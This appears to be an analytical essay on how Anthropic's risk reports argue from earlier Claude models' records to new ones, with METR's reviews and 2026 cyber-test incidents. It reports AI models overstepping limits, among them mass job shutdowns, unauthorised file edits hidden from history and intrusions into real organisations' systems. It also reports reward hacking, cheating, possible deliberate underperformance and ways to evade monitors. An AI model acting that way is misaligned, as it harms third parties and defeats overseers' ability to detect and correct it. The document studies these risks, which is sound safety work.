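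Some engineers consider even this rule too lax. *Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"* (Ladkin, 2013) objects to the words "sufficiently similar" with an invented example. A company has sold 100 temperature sensors, which have run for over half a million hours in total without a dangerous failure. They ran in plants where extreme heat is rare and always leads to a shutdown. A new customer's plant gets that hot for a few hours every day, which is still within the sensor's specification. The company has also replaced some supporting chips, and the new ones report errors more often in extreme conditions. In the old plants, each shutdown restarted the software and cleared its error log. In the new plant nothing clears the log, so it overflows and the sensor stops working about once every two weeks, while its safety rating allows one such failure in about ten years.

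This case is subtler than Ariane 5, because the sensor had been exposed to extreme heat before, but less often and never for long without a restart. Ladkin therefore wanted the inputs in the new use to follow exactly the same statistical distribution as those in the record. He also required perfect detection of failures, and pointed out that the logger, the part that broke in his example, might not have logged its own failure. The hours of operation count under the formulas for clean records only if both conditions are met.

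The IEC later tightened the rule for software. Its technical specification *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016) allows "proven in use" claims only at the lowest two of the standard's four safety levels. A note adds that hidden internal states can change how software runs even when the recorded conditions are the same.

Companies do make such claims for critical equipment. In *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*, Loebl (2013) recalled working for the US nuclear regulator on a case where a company wanted to put its software into new power reactors, arguing that the software had run for decades without a failure.

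### How far the comparison with AI reaches

Ariane 5's engineers had the information they needed to predict the accident. They knew the planned flight path before launch, and the horizontal bias was one of seven variables already identified as possible sources of error. The Board recommended that the team identify every assumption the flight software made about the values it would receive, and check each one against the limits of the equipment. It also thought that suppliers of critical devices should have to declare such limits.

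Nobody can write a complete list of this kind for a language model, because its input can be almost any text and developers can't read from its billions of parameters where its safety training stops working. They can record some ranges, such as the longest task on which they have tested a monitor, or the benchmark scores of the models it has been used on. But the property that matters may be hard to measure, such as a model's ability to tell a test from real use, or nobody may have thought of it.

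The comparison also fits some safety methods better than others. On Ariane 5, engineers kept a component and changed the rocket around it. A developer does much the same when using a monitor built for weaker models, unchanged, on a stronger one. The monitor may have limits that the weaker models never came near, and the developer can look for them. The comparison fits safety training less well, because the developer applies it afresh to each new network and so produces a different component every time.

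Standards bodies are still working out how to treat AI. The third edition of the 61508 standard sorts AI software into three classes. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives its expected publication date as early 2027. The draft of Part 1 that BSI, Britain's standards body, released for comment covers class I, and class II if developers meet additional requirements. It mentions class III only in connection with the hardware that runs it. Broadly, class III is for AI where nobody can yet say which properties would make it safe and how to achieve them, and large language models probably belong there. For now, AI developers set their own conditions for when a new model is similar enough to its predecessors, as Anthropic does in its risk reports.

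## Risk reports for Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.6

Anthropic first published such conditions in October 2025, in a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, which it had released that May. Anthropic (2025) assessed the risk of sabotage, in which a model acts on its own to tamper with an organisation's systems, research or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. It judged the risk "very low, but not completely negligible".

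Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* before any rule required it. They describe it as practice for duties that the company's safety rules, its Responsible Scaling Policy, would impose once its models became more capable. They called it a risk report rather than a safety case because it described the risk they saw without arguing that the risk met a standard set in advance.

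*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) says the team originally planned to make three separate arguments: that the model was too weak to cause a catastrophe, that it did not intend to, and that staff would stop it if it tried. None was strong enough alone, because current models could already do "a lot of quite scary things" without monitoring, nobody could rule out rare lapses in behaviour, and no leading developer had all the monitoring it needed. The team instead combined a few dozen smaller claims. Several relied on Opus 4's similarity to earlier models, which had been unreliable at long tasks and, when researchers told them to scheme, bad at hiding it.

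### Which later models the pilot covered

Anthropic wanted the pilot's argument to apply to later models, so it left out most of the evidence from Opus 4's months of public use. A new model would have no such evidence at release. Anthropic also listed 13 claims that the argument depended on, each with examples of circumstances that would cast doubt on it. The argument covered a later model if none of these circumstances applied.

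Claude Opus 4.1 qualified. Anthropic had built it using methods that it expected to keep the model's behaviour largely the same as Opus 4's, and checked this with a shorter audit than Opus 4's. The audit included SHADE-Arena, a test in which researchers tell a model to do an ordinary task and a secret harmful one while another AI model monitors it for suspicious behaviour. Opus 4.1 gave no more cause for concern than Opus 4 had. It was moderately more capable, and Anthropic's security and oversight had not changed.

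Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not qualify. Sonnet 4.5 was more capable, and both models showed more evaluation awareness, the ability to tell that they were being tested. Anthropic thought covering them would take at least minor revisions to the report. It therefore excluded Haiku 4.5 for its evaluation awareness alone, although none of the 13 entries mentions evaluation awareness by name. Anthropic noticed the problem late in the external review and had to use its judgement. It had already released both models, so excluding them meant only that the pilot's argument did not cover them.

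### The claim about Opus 4.6

When it released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Anthropic promised a sabotage report for every later frontier model that exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. The first was for Claude Opus 4.6, and the changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) dates it to 10 February 2026. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* begins with the argument from past models, which had been secondary in the pilot. It claims that any model trained by the company's current methods in the near future is relatively unlikely to have dangerous coherent misaligned goals. A coherently misaligned model pursues unwanted goals across many situations and tries to avoid discovery. Anthropic thought it had a weaker case against misbehavior that appears only in particular contexts.

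The reasoning goes as follows:

1. Anthropic has deployed Opus 4.5 and earlier models widely, including for fairly high-stakes work.
2. If any of them had been coherently pursuing misaligned goals, people would probably have seen warning signs.
3. Nobody has seen any.
4. So Anthropic's development process tends to produce models without such goals, at least when the models are broadly similar to past ones.
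5. Opus 4.6 is so similar to Opus 4.5 in training and capabilities that its goals are unlikely to be dramatically different, and Anthropic would probably have caught a smaller difference.
6. So Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to have dangerous coherent misaligned goals.

Step 2 concerns the probability of detection, and the evidence for it is uneven. Inside Anthropic, an AI monitor checked at least 10% of Claude's code edits and commands for over 90% of employees. Outside the company, Anthropic had no monitoring aimed at sabotage and relied on users and researchers to report problems. It estimated that the equivalent of dozens of full-time researchers were looking for serious misalignment in its models at any time. But it had made "only modest effort" to find out how reliably people report bad behaviour. An Opus 4.6 incident went unnoticed during a cybersecurity test and came to light later in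 2026.

Nobody has measured the detection probability for public use. The closest measurements come from pre-release audits, which Anthropic tested on models it had deliberately made to misbehave. In one trial, a fully automated auditor identified the planted behaviour in 7 out of 10 cases. One of the three models it missed quietly underperformed at research, which is easy to mistake for lack of skill. In another trial, the auditor rated all four subtly misaligned versions of Claude Sonnet 4 as less aligned than normal ones. All the models in these trials were weaker than Opus 4.6.

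Step 5 treats large and small changes differently. Anthropic considers a large change unlikely because the two models are similar, but it removed some details of that similarity from the public version to protect its intellectual property. It discloses that it scaled up reinforcement learning by an unspecified "large factor". It still found about as much reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as in earlier models, except for a moderate rise in over-eager behaviour when Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its graphical interface.

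Some experiments also support the idea that modest changes in training don't produce coherent misalignment. When Anthropic's researchers tried to create misaligned models on purpose, small changes to the normal training process did not readily produce them. In one study they used heavy-handed training to give a model a hidden objective, and the model still readily revealed it until they trained it intensively not to. These experiments mostly used models from Claude Haiku 3.5 to Sonnet 4, so applying the results to Opus 4.6 again means inferring from weaker models to a stronger one.

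For small changes, Anthropic relies on its tests of Opus 4.6 itself. The argument is therefore only partly inductive, and a model that could fool those tests would undermine it even if every earlier model had been sound.

### The three conditions

Anthropic calls this "not a fully general form of argument" and says that nobody can use it to declare all future Claude models safe in advance. It sets three conditions:

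- Anthropic has experience of deploying a model with similar training.
- That earlier model is not dramatically less capable than the new one.
- The earlier model showed no significant early warning signs of coherent misaligned goals, although Anthropic could see a good deal of its use and researchers inside and outside the company were actively looking for them.

Developers can check these conditions only one generation at a time, once the earlier model has a record and the new one exists. The second condition had become harder to meet by April 2026, when Anthropic could offer only a weaker version of the argument for Claude Mythos Preview after a much larger jump in capability.

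Anthropic also describes two ways the argument could fail even if the models are similar. Someone could poison the training data or otherwise sabotage training, which could change a model's goals without changing its capabilities. Or a misaligned model might decide that it could not risk being caught, and so do nothing noticeable for many months after release. Anthropic finds this second possibility very unlikely in current models, because it would expect less careful models to have failed visibly first. This reasoning holds only if the ability to hide develops gradually enough for people to catch a clumsy attempt before a model makes a competent one.

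The short intervals between releases make the second possibility harder to dismiss. Opus 4.5, the most similar predecessor, had been public for less than three months when Opus 4.6 came out. Older models had longer records but were less similar.

### The appendix on continuity

In an appendix, Anthropic explains what it can learn about a model from its predecessor if development follows "a gradual ramp". One example is scheming, in which a model pursues hidden goals while deceiving the people in charge of it. When researchers deliberately tried to make Opus 4.5 scheme, it schemed too clumsily to escape notice. If Opus 4.6 is not much more capable, it should also be unable to scheme well enough to evade all of Anthropic's tests.

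The pilot contained the same argument about Opus 4 and its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7. But the SHADE-Arena scores do not rise steadily. When another model could read their reasoning, Sonnet 3.7 completed the secret task unnoticed in 11% of attempts and Opus 4 in none, because Opus 4 kept mentioning the task in its reasoning despite clear instructions not to. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 18% of attempts. The set-up may have differed between the two reports, but the scores give little reason to expect a model to hide about as well as its predecessor.

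The appendix also compares behaviour before and after release. A model that behaved well only under test should act differently once it confidently identifies its use as real. Anthropic saw no major, safety-relevant change in its past models between internal tests, use by staff, ordinary public use and high-stakes use. The faults it found after release had generally shown up in testing too. For example, testers had already seen Sonnet 3.7 "hardcode" tests, that is, write code that passes specific tests without solving the underlying problem.

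This comparison is good evidence against a model that feigns good behaviour in testing but stops soon after release. It is weaker evidence against one that waits for a rare opportunity, and Anthropic concedes that the comparison alone cannot rule out models that consistently evade detection. Testing also had ordinary gaps. After releasing Opus 4, Anthropic found that in long conversations the model could end up encouraging simulated users who had serious delusions. Earlier tests had looked reassuring, largely because Opus 4 gently rebutted such beliefs at the start of a conversation. Anthropic did not think this affected the risk of sabotage.

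Opus 4.5 and earlier Claude models also ran or scored many of the tests of Opus 4.6. Anthropic trusted these models mainly because of dozens of hours of human checks, but it also cited Opus 4.5's good behaviour in use. An unnoticed fault in Opus 4.5 could therefore weaken both the argument from past models' records and the tests of Opus 4.6.

### What would put a new model outside the report

The Opus 4.6 report has its own table of 13 claims and the circumstances that would cast doubt on them. Crossing a limit does not show that a model is dangerous. It means that the report no longer covers the model without further investigation. The limits that involve numbers are these:

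| Circumstance | Compared with |
|---|---|
| At least 5 times as many reinforcement learning episodes, or a gain from pre-training equal to 5 times the compute | The previous covered model in real use |
| A gain in reasoning equal to at least three months of progress at the early-2025 frontier | Opus 4.6 |
| A score above 60% on SHADE-Arena | A fixed score |
| A new method that lets a model fail less than half as often on a sabotage test | Opus 4.6 |
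| Fewer than 25 technical staff with meaningful sight of the model's behaviour in a risky setting | A fixed number |
| Any new fine-tuning for a widely used model, except small patches that use under 5% of the earlier fine-tuning compute | The model already assessed |

Anthropic presents these as examples and does not derive the figures from data. Most of them, including the fivefold limit, the three months and the 5%, are unchanged from the pilot.

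The fivefold limit on reinforcement learning is easy to check because it counts episodes, each of which is one attempt at a training task. The limit on pre-training requires an estimate, because better methods can produce the same gain as more computing power. The natural evidence for a factor of five would be a history of models that grew by nearly that much without any change in their goals, but Anthropic has not published one. For the pilot, it gave an outside reviewer an estimate of the increase from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4, which the reviewer could not verify directly.

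The baseline for the fivefold limit also moves forward with each model the report covers. If the next two models after Opus 4.6 each used four times as many episodes as the model before, the second would use sixteen times as many as Opus 4.6, and neither would have crossed the limit.

The reasoning limit could stop that drift, because it always compares the new model with Opus 4.6. But Anthropic names no test for measuring "three months of early-2025 frontier progress". Staff would have to choose the benchmarks, and the result could depend on which ones they chose.

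The 60% limit was new in the Opus 4.6 report. Opus 4.6 scored 18% with its reasoning on and monitored, and 16% with it off. Anthropic admits that SHADE-Arena has no human baseline or other basis for a precise threshold, and writes only that a score above 60% would "clearly be reason for concern". A model could triple Opus 4.6's score and still stay under the limit. The rule about halving the failure rate sets almost the same limit. Opus 4.6 failed 82% of the time with its reasoning on, so a model that failed less than half as often would succeed more than 59% of the time.

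The exemption for small patches has the weakest basis, because Anthropic warns that a small amount of fine-tuning can significantly change a model's alignment. The amount of compute is therefore a poor guide to the risk, and the exemption depends mostly on its second requirement, that Anthropic have good reason to expect no substantial change in the relevant behaviour. Such expectations can be wrong, as OpenAI's were about its sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

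Anthropic repeated the claim about prior models and the continuity appendix in its company-wide *Risk Report* (2026) the same month. It expects to publish further editions every three to six months, so someone will have to judge each time whether the latest model is similar enough to earlier ones.

### METR's reviews

Anthropic gave unredacted versions of both sabotage reports to METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the risk from Opus 4 was low, that the report also covered Opus 4.1, and that the risk would be low for any other model within the report's scope.

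METR was less convinced by some of the reasoning. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 would have to write out any deceptive plan in its chain of thought, where people could see it. METR replied that a model might learn to hide bad intentions or recognise a test without written reasoning, and that training could teach it to do so by penalising what it wrote. Anthropic first told METR that Opus 4 had faced negligible pressure of this kind. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It blamed internal miscommunication and revised parts of the report. Judging how similar two models are requires knowing how they were trained, and even the developer was initially mistaken about this for Opus 4.

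Anthropic had written that Opus 4's unreliability fitted a gradual improvement over several models, and that a model would gain little by pretending to be weak, because people would then trust it with less. METR also questioned this argument. It thought a misaligned model might have reason to pretend, in order to mislead researchers about the long-term trend while it waited for a better opportunity.

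Even so, METR also relied on the record of past models. It was concerned that evaluation awareness might have made the tests Anthropic relied on less reliable, but it found the problem less worrying because of "experience with previous models" and Opus 4's limited capabilities. It also asked Anthropic to say how much weight it gave the continuity argument compared with test results and informal observations.

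METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 report twice, first as it stood on 11 February and then after Anthropic revised it in March. It recommends the first version of its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). In that version, the reviewers again agreed that the overall risk was very low but not negligible. However, they disputed the inference from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. After seeing confidential information about scale and training, and drawing on their own uncertain measurements, they concluded that the changes were too significant for Opus 4.5's behaviour to provide strong assurance about its successor. They asked for experimental evidence that similar changes had not affected alignment before.

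METR classed this as a minor issue, since it was very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion. The March version of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) is milder, describing the changes as "plausibly significant enough" to prevent strong assurance, and in it METR no longer asks for experiments. METR also moved from mostly agreeing to agreeing that models trained by Anthropic's current methods are unlikely to have dangerous goals. Anthropic could veto publication of either review, and METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less about the differences in scale and training. METR states that none of its major conclusions depended on the withheld information, but outsiders still cannot check how similar the two models were.

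METR's two main objections concerned other evidence. It thought evaluation awareness and repeated misbehaviour weakened the tests of Opus 4.6's alignment, and that Anthropic had not convincingly shown what the model was unable to do. METR was "uncertain" whether Opus 4.6 was incapable of hiding misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests.

Some of METR's findings also bear on the condition about warning signs. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, METR found 5 runs in which Opus 4.5 cheated and 19 in which Opus 4.6 did. The set-up and the methods for detecting cheating differed, so the comparison is rough. On another set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs, probably over twice as often as Opus 4.5. METR did not regard cheating as strong evidence of coherent misaligned goals, but it pointed out that Anthropic had never said how much misbehaviour,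 or what kind, would count as such evidence. Without a limit set in advance, a developer can keep accepting worse behaviour, as NASA kept accepting worse erosion of the shuttle's O-rings.

METR also objected that Anthropic had dropped one of the pilot's 13 entries. Under that entry, the report's assurance would no longer apply if another major AI developer began to use a Claude model at scale, possibly with weaker safeguards. METR still mostly agreed that the risk would be low for later models within the report's scope.

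METR based its overall verdict partly on Opus 4.6's record after release, which Anthropic could not have had beforehand. By the time of the review, the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic new display of capability, and METR wrote that it would otherwise have been less confident.

METR also extrapolated from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, but reached a worrying conclusion. Its preliminary results suggested that Opus 4.5 could sometimes evade monitoring competently with its reasoning switched off, so METR expected that Opus 4.6 probably could too, although it had not yet tested this. This inference is more reliable than Anthropic's inference from Opus 4.5's clumsy scheming, because new models usually keep their predecessors' abilities and add others. An old model's abilities are therefore better evidence of what its successor can do than its inabilities are of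 what its successor can't.

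## Claude Mythos Preview and the effect of a large capability jump

Anthropic's argument from past models requires that the earlier model not be dramatically less capable than the new one. Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, two months after the Opus 4.6 report, strained this condition. Anthropic gave access only to selected partners, for defensive cybersecurity. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published the same day as the announcement, stated that the gap from Opus 4.6 was larger than the gaps between earlier releases, and that the company therefore gave the argument from past models "less overall weight".

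### The size of the jump

It takes at least three models to show a jump. In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic gives scores for three generations on five tests of AI research work:

| Test | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up of code for training a language model | 16.5× | 34× | 51.9× |
| Error in forecasting a time series (lower is better) | 5.71 | 5.80 | 4.55 |
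| Best score in training a four-legged robot | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 |
| Pass rate of a new compiler on complex tests | 69.4% | 65.8% | 77.2% |
| Internal research suite | 0.604 | 0.612 | 0.650 |

On four of the five, the step to Mythos Preview was much larger than the step before it. On the first, the two steps were about equal.

The change in hacking ability was starker. Opus 4.6 exploited a set of flaws in the Firefox browser only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so reliably. On CyberGym, where a model must reproduce known flaws in 1,507 tasks, the success rate rose from 67% to 83%.

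Anthropic also combined hundreds of benchmarks into a single index. It fitted one straight line to its leading models' scores up to a chosen date and another to their scores after it. The later line was 1.86 to 4.3 times as steep, depending on the date chosen. The estimate for Mythos Preview is imprecise because few benchmarks are hard enough for it.

Anthropic did not publish a check of Mythos Preview against the Opus 4.6 report's list of circumstances that would put a new model outside its scope, but outsiders can do part of that check. The list limits gains in reasoning to three months of progress at the early-2025 frontier, and Mythos Preview very probably exceeded that limit. The two models were released about two months apart, and even at 1.86 times the old pace, that amounts to nearly four months of progress. This estimate is rough because the index covers more than reasoning. Mythos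 Preview had also gone through new fine-tuning, which by itself called for a new audit.

Mythos Preview stayed within the limits on covert ability. On SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a secret harmful task unnoticed, it succeeded in 4–5% of attempts with its reasoning visible, far below the limit of 60%. Opus 4.6 now scored 0–3%, after Anthropic switched to a stronger monitor. Nobody outside the company can check the limits on reinforcement learning and pre-training, because Anthropic has not published the figures.

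In the April update, Anthropic wrote that it would probably redo its analysis for any training run that could plausibly change its assessment of the risk. The update contains this statement instead of a new list of limits or an appendix on continuity.

### A new basis for the argument

In February, Anthropic relied on wide use of its earlier models to expose any coherent misaligned goals. In April, it reasoned that those models lacked the covert capabilities to hide such goals reliably under heavy use. Covert capabilities are a model's abilities to act or reason against its developer's wishes without anyone noticing. Both arguments support the premise that someone would have noticed a serious fault.

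The April version deals better with deception, since a million users offer little protection against a model that can fool all of them. But under this version, the record is valuable only because the past models were weak, so each gain in covert ability will make the next clean record less informative. METR also had doubts about whether Opus 4.6 was that weak.

Anthropic kept the continuity argument because a model can gain skill without changing its goals. It judged that "there is still a valid continuity argument" based on the parts of development most relevant to alignment. If a new technique made Mythos Preview a better programmer without changing the training that shapes its goals, the past record of that training would still be some evidence of how reliable it is.

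The public version omits the details that would settle the matter. A footnote at the end of this passage marks text that Anthropic removed to protect its intellectual property. According to the system card, the identifiable gains came from specific advances by human researchers, but Anthropic withholds the details of those too. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the advances also changed the training that shapes the model's goals. On Norton's account, facts of this kind justify or undermine an induction.

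Anthropic gave no figure for the reduced weight. When it summarized three kinds of evidence about training in rough order of importance, it put experience with prior models last. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* called the argument weak and noted that Anthropic admits this. The criticism is fair, though Anthropic was no longer relying heavily on the argument.

### Experiments with deliberately misaligned models

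The jump also weakened the evidence from models that Anthropic's researchers had misaligned on purpose. The researchers had found it difficult to produce coherent misalignment through small changes in training. In February, Anthropic counted this as some evidence about Opus 4.6, even though the experiments had used weaker models. In April, it wrote that Mythos Preview is "much more capable" than the Claude Sonnet 4 models in its main study, which "significantly limits" confidence that the findings apply.

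Capability matters because some of these findings may reflect the models' lack of skill. The misaligned models in the main study behaved badly in only some settings, and models that researchers had trained to lie about certain subjects readily admitted it when pressed. After the same faulty training, a more capable model might pursue its goal more consistently and guard it better. Only experiments on models that capable could show whether this happens.

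Anthropic also tests its auditors on deliberately misaligned models, and here too the auditors succeeded on weaker models. In one exercise, a person working with an automated auditor identified all three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that researchers had trained to undermine Anthropic, without wrongly flagging two harmless ones. But the researchers had not explicitly trained those three to conceal their behavior. They worked extensively to make the fault hard to discover in only one major exercise, which used Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model from 2024.

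In the most recent exercise, the audit missed a behaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into a model: inserting bugs into code, but only after several sessions with the same memory file. The audit never reproduced those conditions, so it had little chance of seeing the behaviour. Anthropic's monitoring of real use did detect it, as did its training-data monitoring when staff applied it to the data used to create the fault. The company also said that its own staff don't currently use models in a way that would trigger the behaviour. A new tool could change that, and a record from before the change would not show the new risk.

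### Better behaved but riskier

Mythos Preview was the best-aligned model Anthropic had released, by almost every measure the company has. Deceptive behaviour in Anthropic's tests and the success rate of attempts to misuse the model both fell by more than half compared with Opus 4.6. Yet Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "very low, but higher than for previous models".

Anthropic explains this by comparing two mountain guides. A seasoned guide is more careful than a novice but may still put clients in more danger, because people hire the seasoned guide for harder climbs and go to more remote places. In the same way, a more capable model can do more damage when it does misbehave, its methods are harder for an ordinary user to follow, and people give it more access and watch it less. If misbehaviour becomes half as frequent but each case does three times as much harm, the expected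 harm rises by half. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

The argument from past models concerns only how a new model is likely to behave, so risk can rise even if the argument is correct. Anthropic concluded that it would probably rate a much more capable model with the same tendencies as riskier still, and that safeguards therefore have to improve faster than before to keep risk from rising.

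### What the first review missed

Anthropic noticed during training that the model was unusually capable. For the first time, it held back a new model from wide internal use for a 24-hour alignment review. Staff ran about a dozen quick assessments, found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, and made an early version available inside the company on 24 February.

The most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored internal use, where Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents. When a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation job, it shut down all similar jobs for every user, despite specific warnings to be careful. In another case, it found a way to edit files without permission and then kept the edits out of the change history. Anthropic admits it was "not aware of the level of risk" when it first used these versions.

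The review missed this for several reasons. The automated auditor imitates very long working sessions poorly, and such incidents tend to happen in those sessions. Only a small group had access, which limited the variety of tasks, and the short deadline led staff to focus on obvious faults. The worst behaviour was also very rare. Monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. At a rate of one in a million, 100,000 test sessions would have about a 10% chance of including at least one case, even if they matched real use perfectly.

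Some warning signs had appeared in past models. Opus 4.6 also took concerning actions to get around obstacles, and did so more often than the early versions of Mythos Preview. Anthropic believes the incidents were reckless attempts to finish an assigned task, with no hidden goal behind them. If so, the tendency carried over from one generation to the next, as the argument predicts, but Mythos Preview's greater skill made the consequences worse.

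Anthropic then added training exercises that penalised such behaviour and saw no incidents as severe in the final version. But that version had been in use for less than six weeks when the update came out.

The update also discloses mistakes in Anthropic's own work. In the most relevant one, a technical error let the software that scores responses see the model's written reasoning (its chain of thought) in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, covering computer use, office work and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. Anthropic tries to prevent this because, as METR had warned, scoring a model's reasoning can teach it to hide its intentions. Anthropic does not know how much the error affected Mythos Preview, but thinks it may have made the model better at keeping secrets. On SHADE-Arena, the model's advantage over Opus 4.6 came from not mentioning the secret task in its reasoning.

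The same error had affected Opus 4.6, so the similarity between the two models included a mistake that could have improved Opus 4.6's ability to hide its intentions. Anthropic also found errors in its monitoring, evaluation and security. It did not consider any of them a significant safety risk for Mythos Preview, but wrote that they reflected a standard of rigour that would be insufficient for more capable models.

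### What replaced the lost evidence

Past models offered less support, so Anthropic relied more on evidence about Mythos Preview itself. Its alignment assessment combined simulated scenarios with records of the model's real work inside the company. The records were especially valuable because they covered behavior outside of tests, and a model might behave well only when it is being tested.

Anthropic also reviewed several hundred thousand transcripts from training. To test this monitoring, staff ran a key part of it on known examples of reward hacking, and it caught about 90% of them often enough to raise a serious alarm. They then let Mythos Preview rewrite examples that the monitor had reliably caught, showing the model the monitor's reasoning between attempts. After up to ten rounds, about 40% of these examples no longer raised a serious alarm. Anthropic considers that test unrealistically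 hard, because it doesn't train its models against the monitor.

The assessment is convincing only if Mythos Preview could not have deceived the people running it, and Anthropic's evidence for that was "moderately strong". The results were also uneven. In one test, researchers told each model to take a certain action 1% of the time and put a random code in the prompt to help it decide when. Over 4,000 trials, a model following the instruction would have taken the action about 40 times. Opus 4.6 took it 8 times and Mythos Preview twice. A model that could deliberately act as rarely as 1% of the time might misbehave without being caught in testing, so poor performance is reassuring if it is genuine. Anthropic found the result surprising and could not rule out that Mythos Preview had underperformed deliberately, though it thought this unlikely.

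The safety case for Mythos Preview also still relied partly on the record of Opus 4.6, because Anthropic used that model to monitor Mythos Preview's work and to score some of its tests. This had the same weakness as using Opus 4.5 to test Opus 4.6. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that the reliability of such assessments isn't yet critical, because models at this level seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe even before any testing is considered. On that view, much of the reassurance comes from prior beliefs.

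Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview mainly because of the model's hacking ability, and the limited release directly reduced the risk. The Opus 4.6 report had considered eight ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic dropped two of them, sabotage inside other AI companies and sabotage inside governments. But with fewer users, there were fewer people who might notice a fault, so Mythos Preview could not build up the kind of public record that Anthropic had cited for Opus 4.5.

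### Mythos 5 and Model 2

Anthropic's next models were smaller steps in capability. By June 2026 it had a new model in two configurations, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. A correction that month to the system card from Anthropic (2026) rates the alignment risk as "very low". In tests, Anthropic found Mythos 5 slightly less well aligned than Mythos Preview, and its written reasoning was denser and harder to interpret.

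In August, Anthropic disclosed an internal model it calls Model 2. *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi's commentary on the company's August report, says that Model 2 is only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on Anthropic's capability index, or about a month of progress. But Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic considers Model 2 somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, but not by as large a jump as the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

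These smaller steps meet the condition on capability again, but they don't restore the confidence lost with the large one. If Mythos Preview had a hidden fault, a similar successor would probably have it too. Confidence can grow only as the newer models build up their own records, and those records count only if somebody would notice a failure. In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the alignment risk from "very low" to "low" after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

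Model 2 will add little to the public record. Anthropic's staff use it heavily for programming and generating data, but the company has no plans to release it, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026). Detecting any fault in Model 2 will therefore depend almost entirely on Anthropic's own monitoring.

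## The 2026 cyber-test incidents and what the record had missed

When Anthropic argues from past models, it assumes that somebody would have noticed a serious fault. In the summer of 2026 the company searched its old cybersecurity tests and found that Claude models had broken into other organisations' computers, in one case as early as January, without anyone noticing.

### Four intrusions

The search began because another company, OpenAI, disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The programmer Willison (2026) explained that the models were trying to get the solutions to the test OpenAI was running.

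Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three intrusions into real systems, the earliest in April. Staff began looking on 23 July and had found all three by the next day, so the evidence was not hard to find. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic was able to reach had detected anything.

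All three incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve hidden text. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. It did so in four separate runs, downloading user data and deleting records.
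- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious code in a public software repository and went on to enter a security company's database.
- An unreleased research model broke into an unrelated organisation's system, then stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.

Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress asked in a follow-up letter whether Anthropic could now affirm that these three incidents were the only ones. Anthropic had missed a fourth intrusion because the AI agent it used to find the relevant transcripts had overlooked the set that contained it. Staff came across that set in August while gathering material for METR, and Anthropic disclosed the intrusion on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

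By then Anthropic had widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

The scan found all four known cases, which is some evidence that it works, but four is a small sample. A scan that catches only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. Anthropic also knew what those four looked like before it ran the scan. The first pass looked for traces of the internet, so the scan could not detect misbehaviour that stayed inside a test environment.

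### The January incident and the February report

The fourth intrusion, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model had accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software prevented this, and seven later attempts failed too. Between attempts, it broke into a third party's machine, collected credentials, changed settings and read one person's personal information. The session ended when the model used up its text allowance.

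A few weeks later, Anthropic argued in its report on Opus 4.6 that the model was very unlikely to have dangerous misaligned goals, partly because nobody had seen warning signs of such goals in earlier models. The January incident does not strictly contradict this argument, because it involved Opus 4.6 itself rather than an earlier model. The model also tried eight times to quit, which suggests it was not pursuing a hidden plan. Overreach by Opus 4.6 was also public knowledge, since Anthropic disclosed in February that the model had sent unauthorised emails and aggressively acquired authentication tokens, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*.

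The incident does weaken the other premise, that people would probably have seen warning signs if there were any. While Anthropic was assessing Opus 4.6 for release, an early version of the model broke into a stranger's computer, and nobody knew for about seven months. METR reviewed the report twice in that time without knowing about the break-in.

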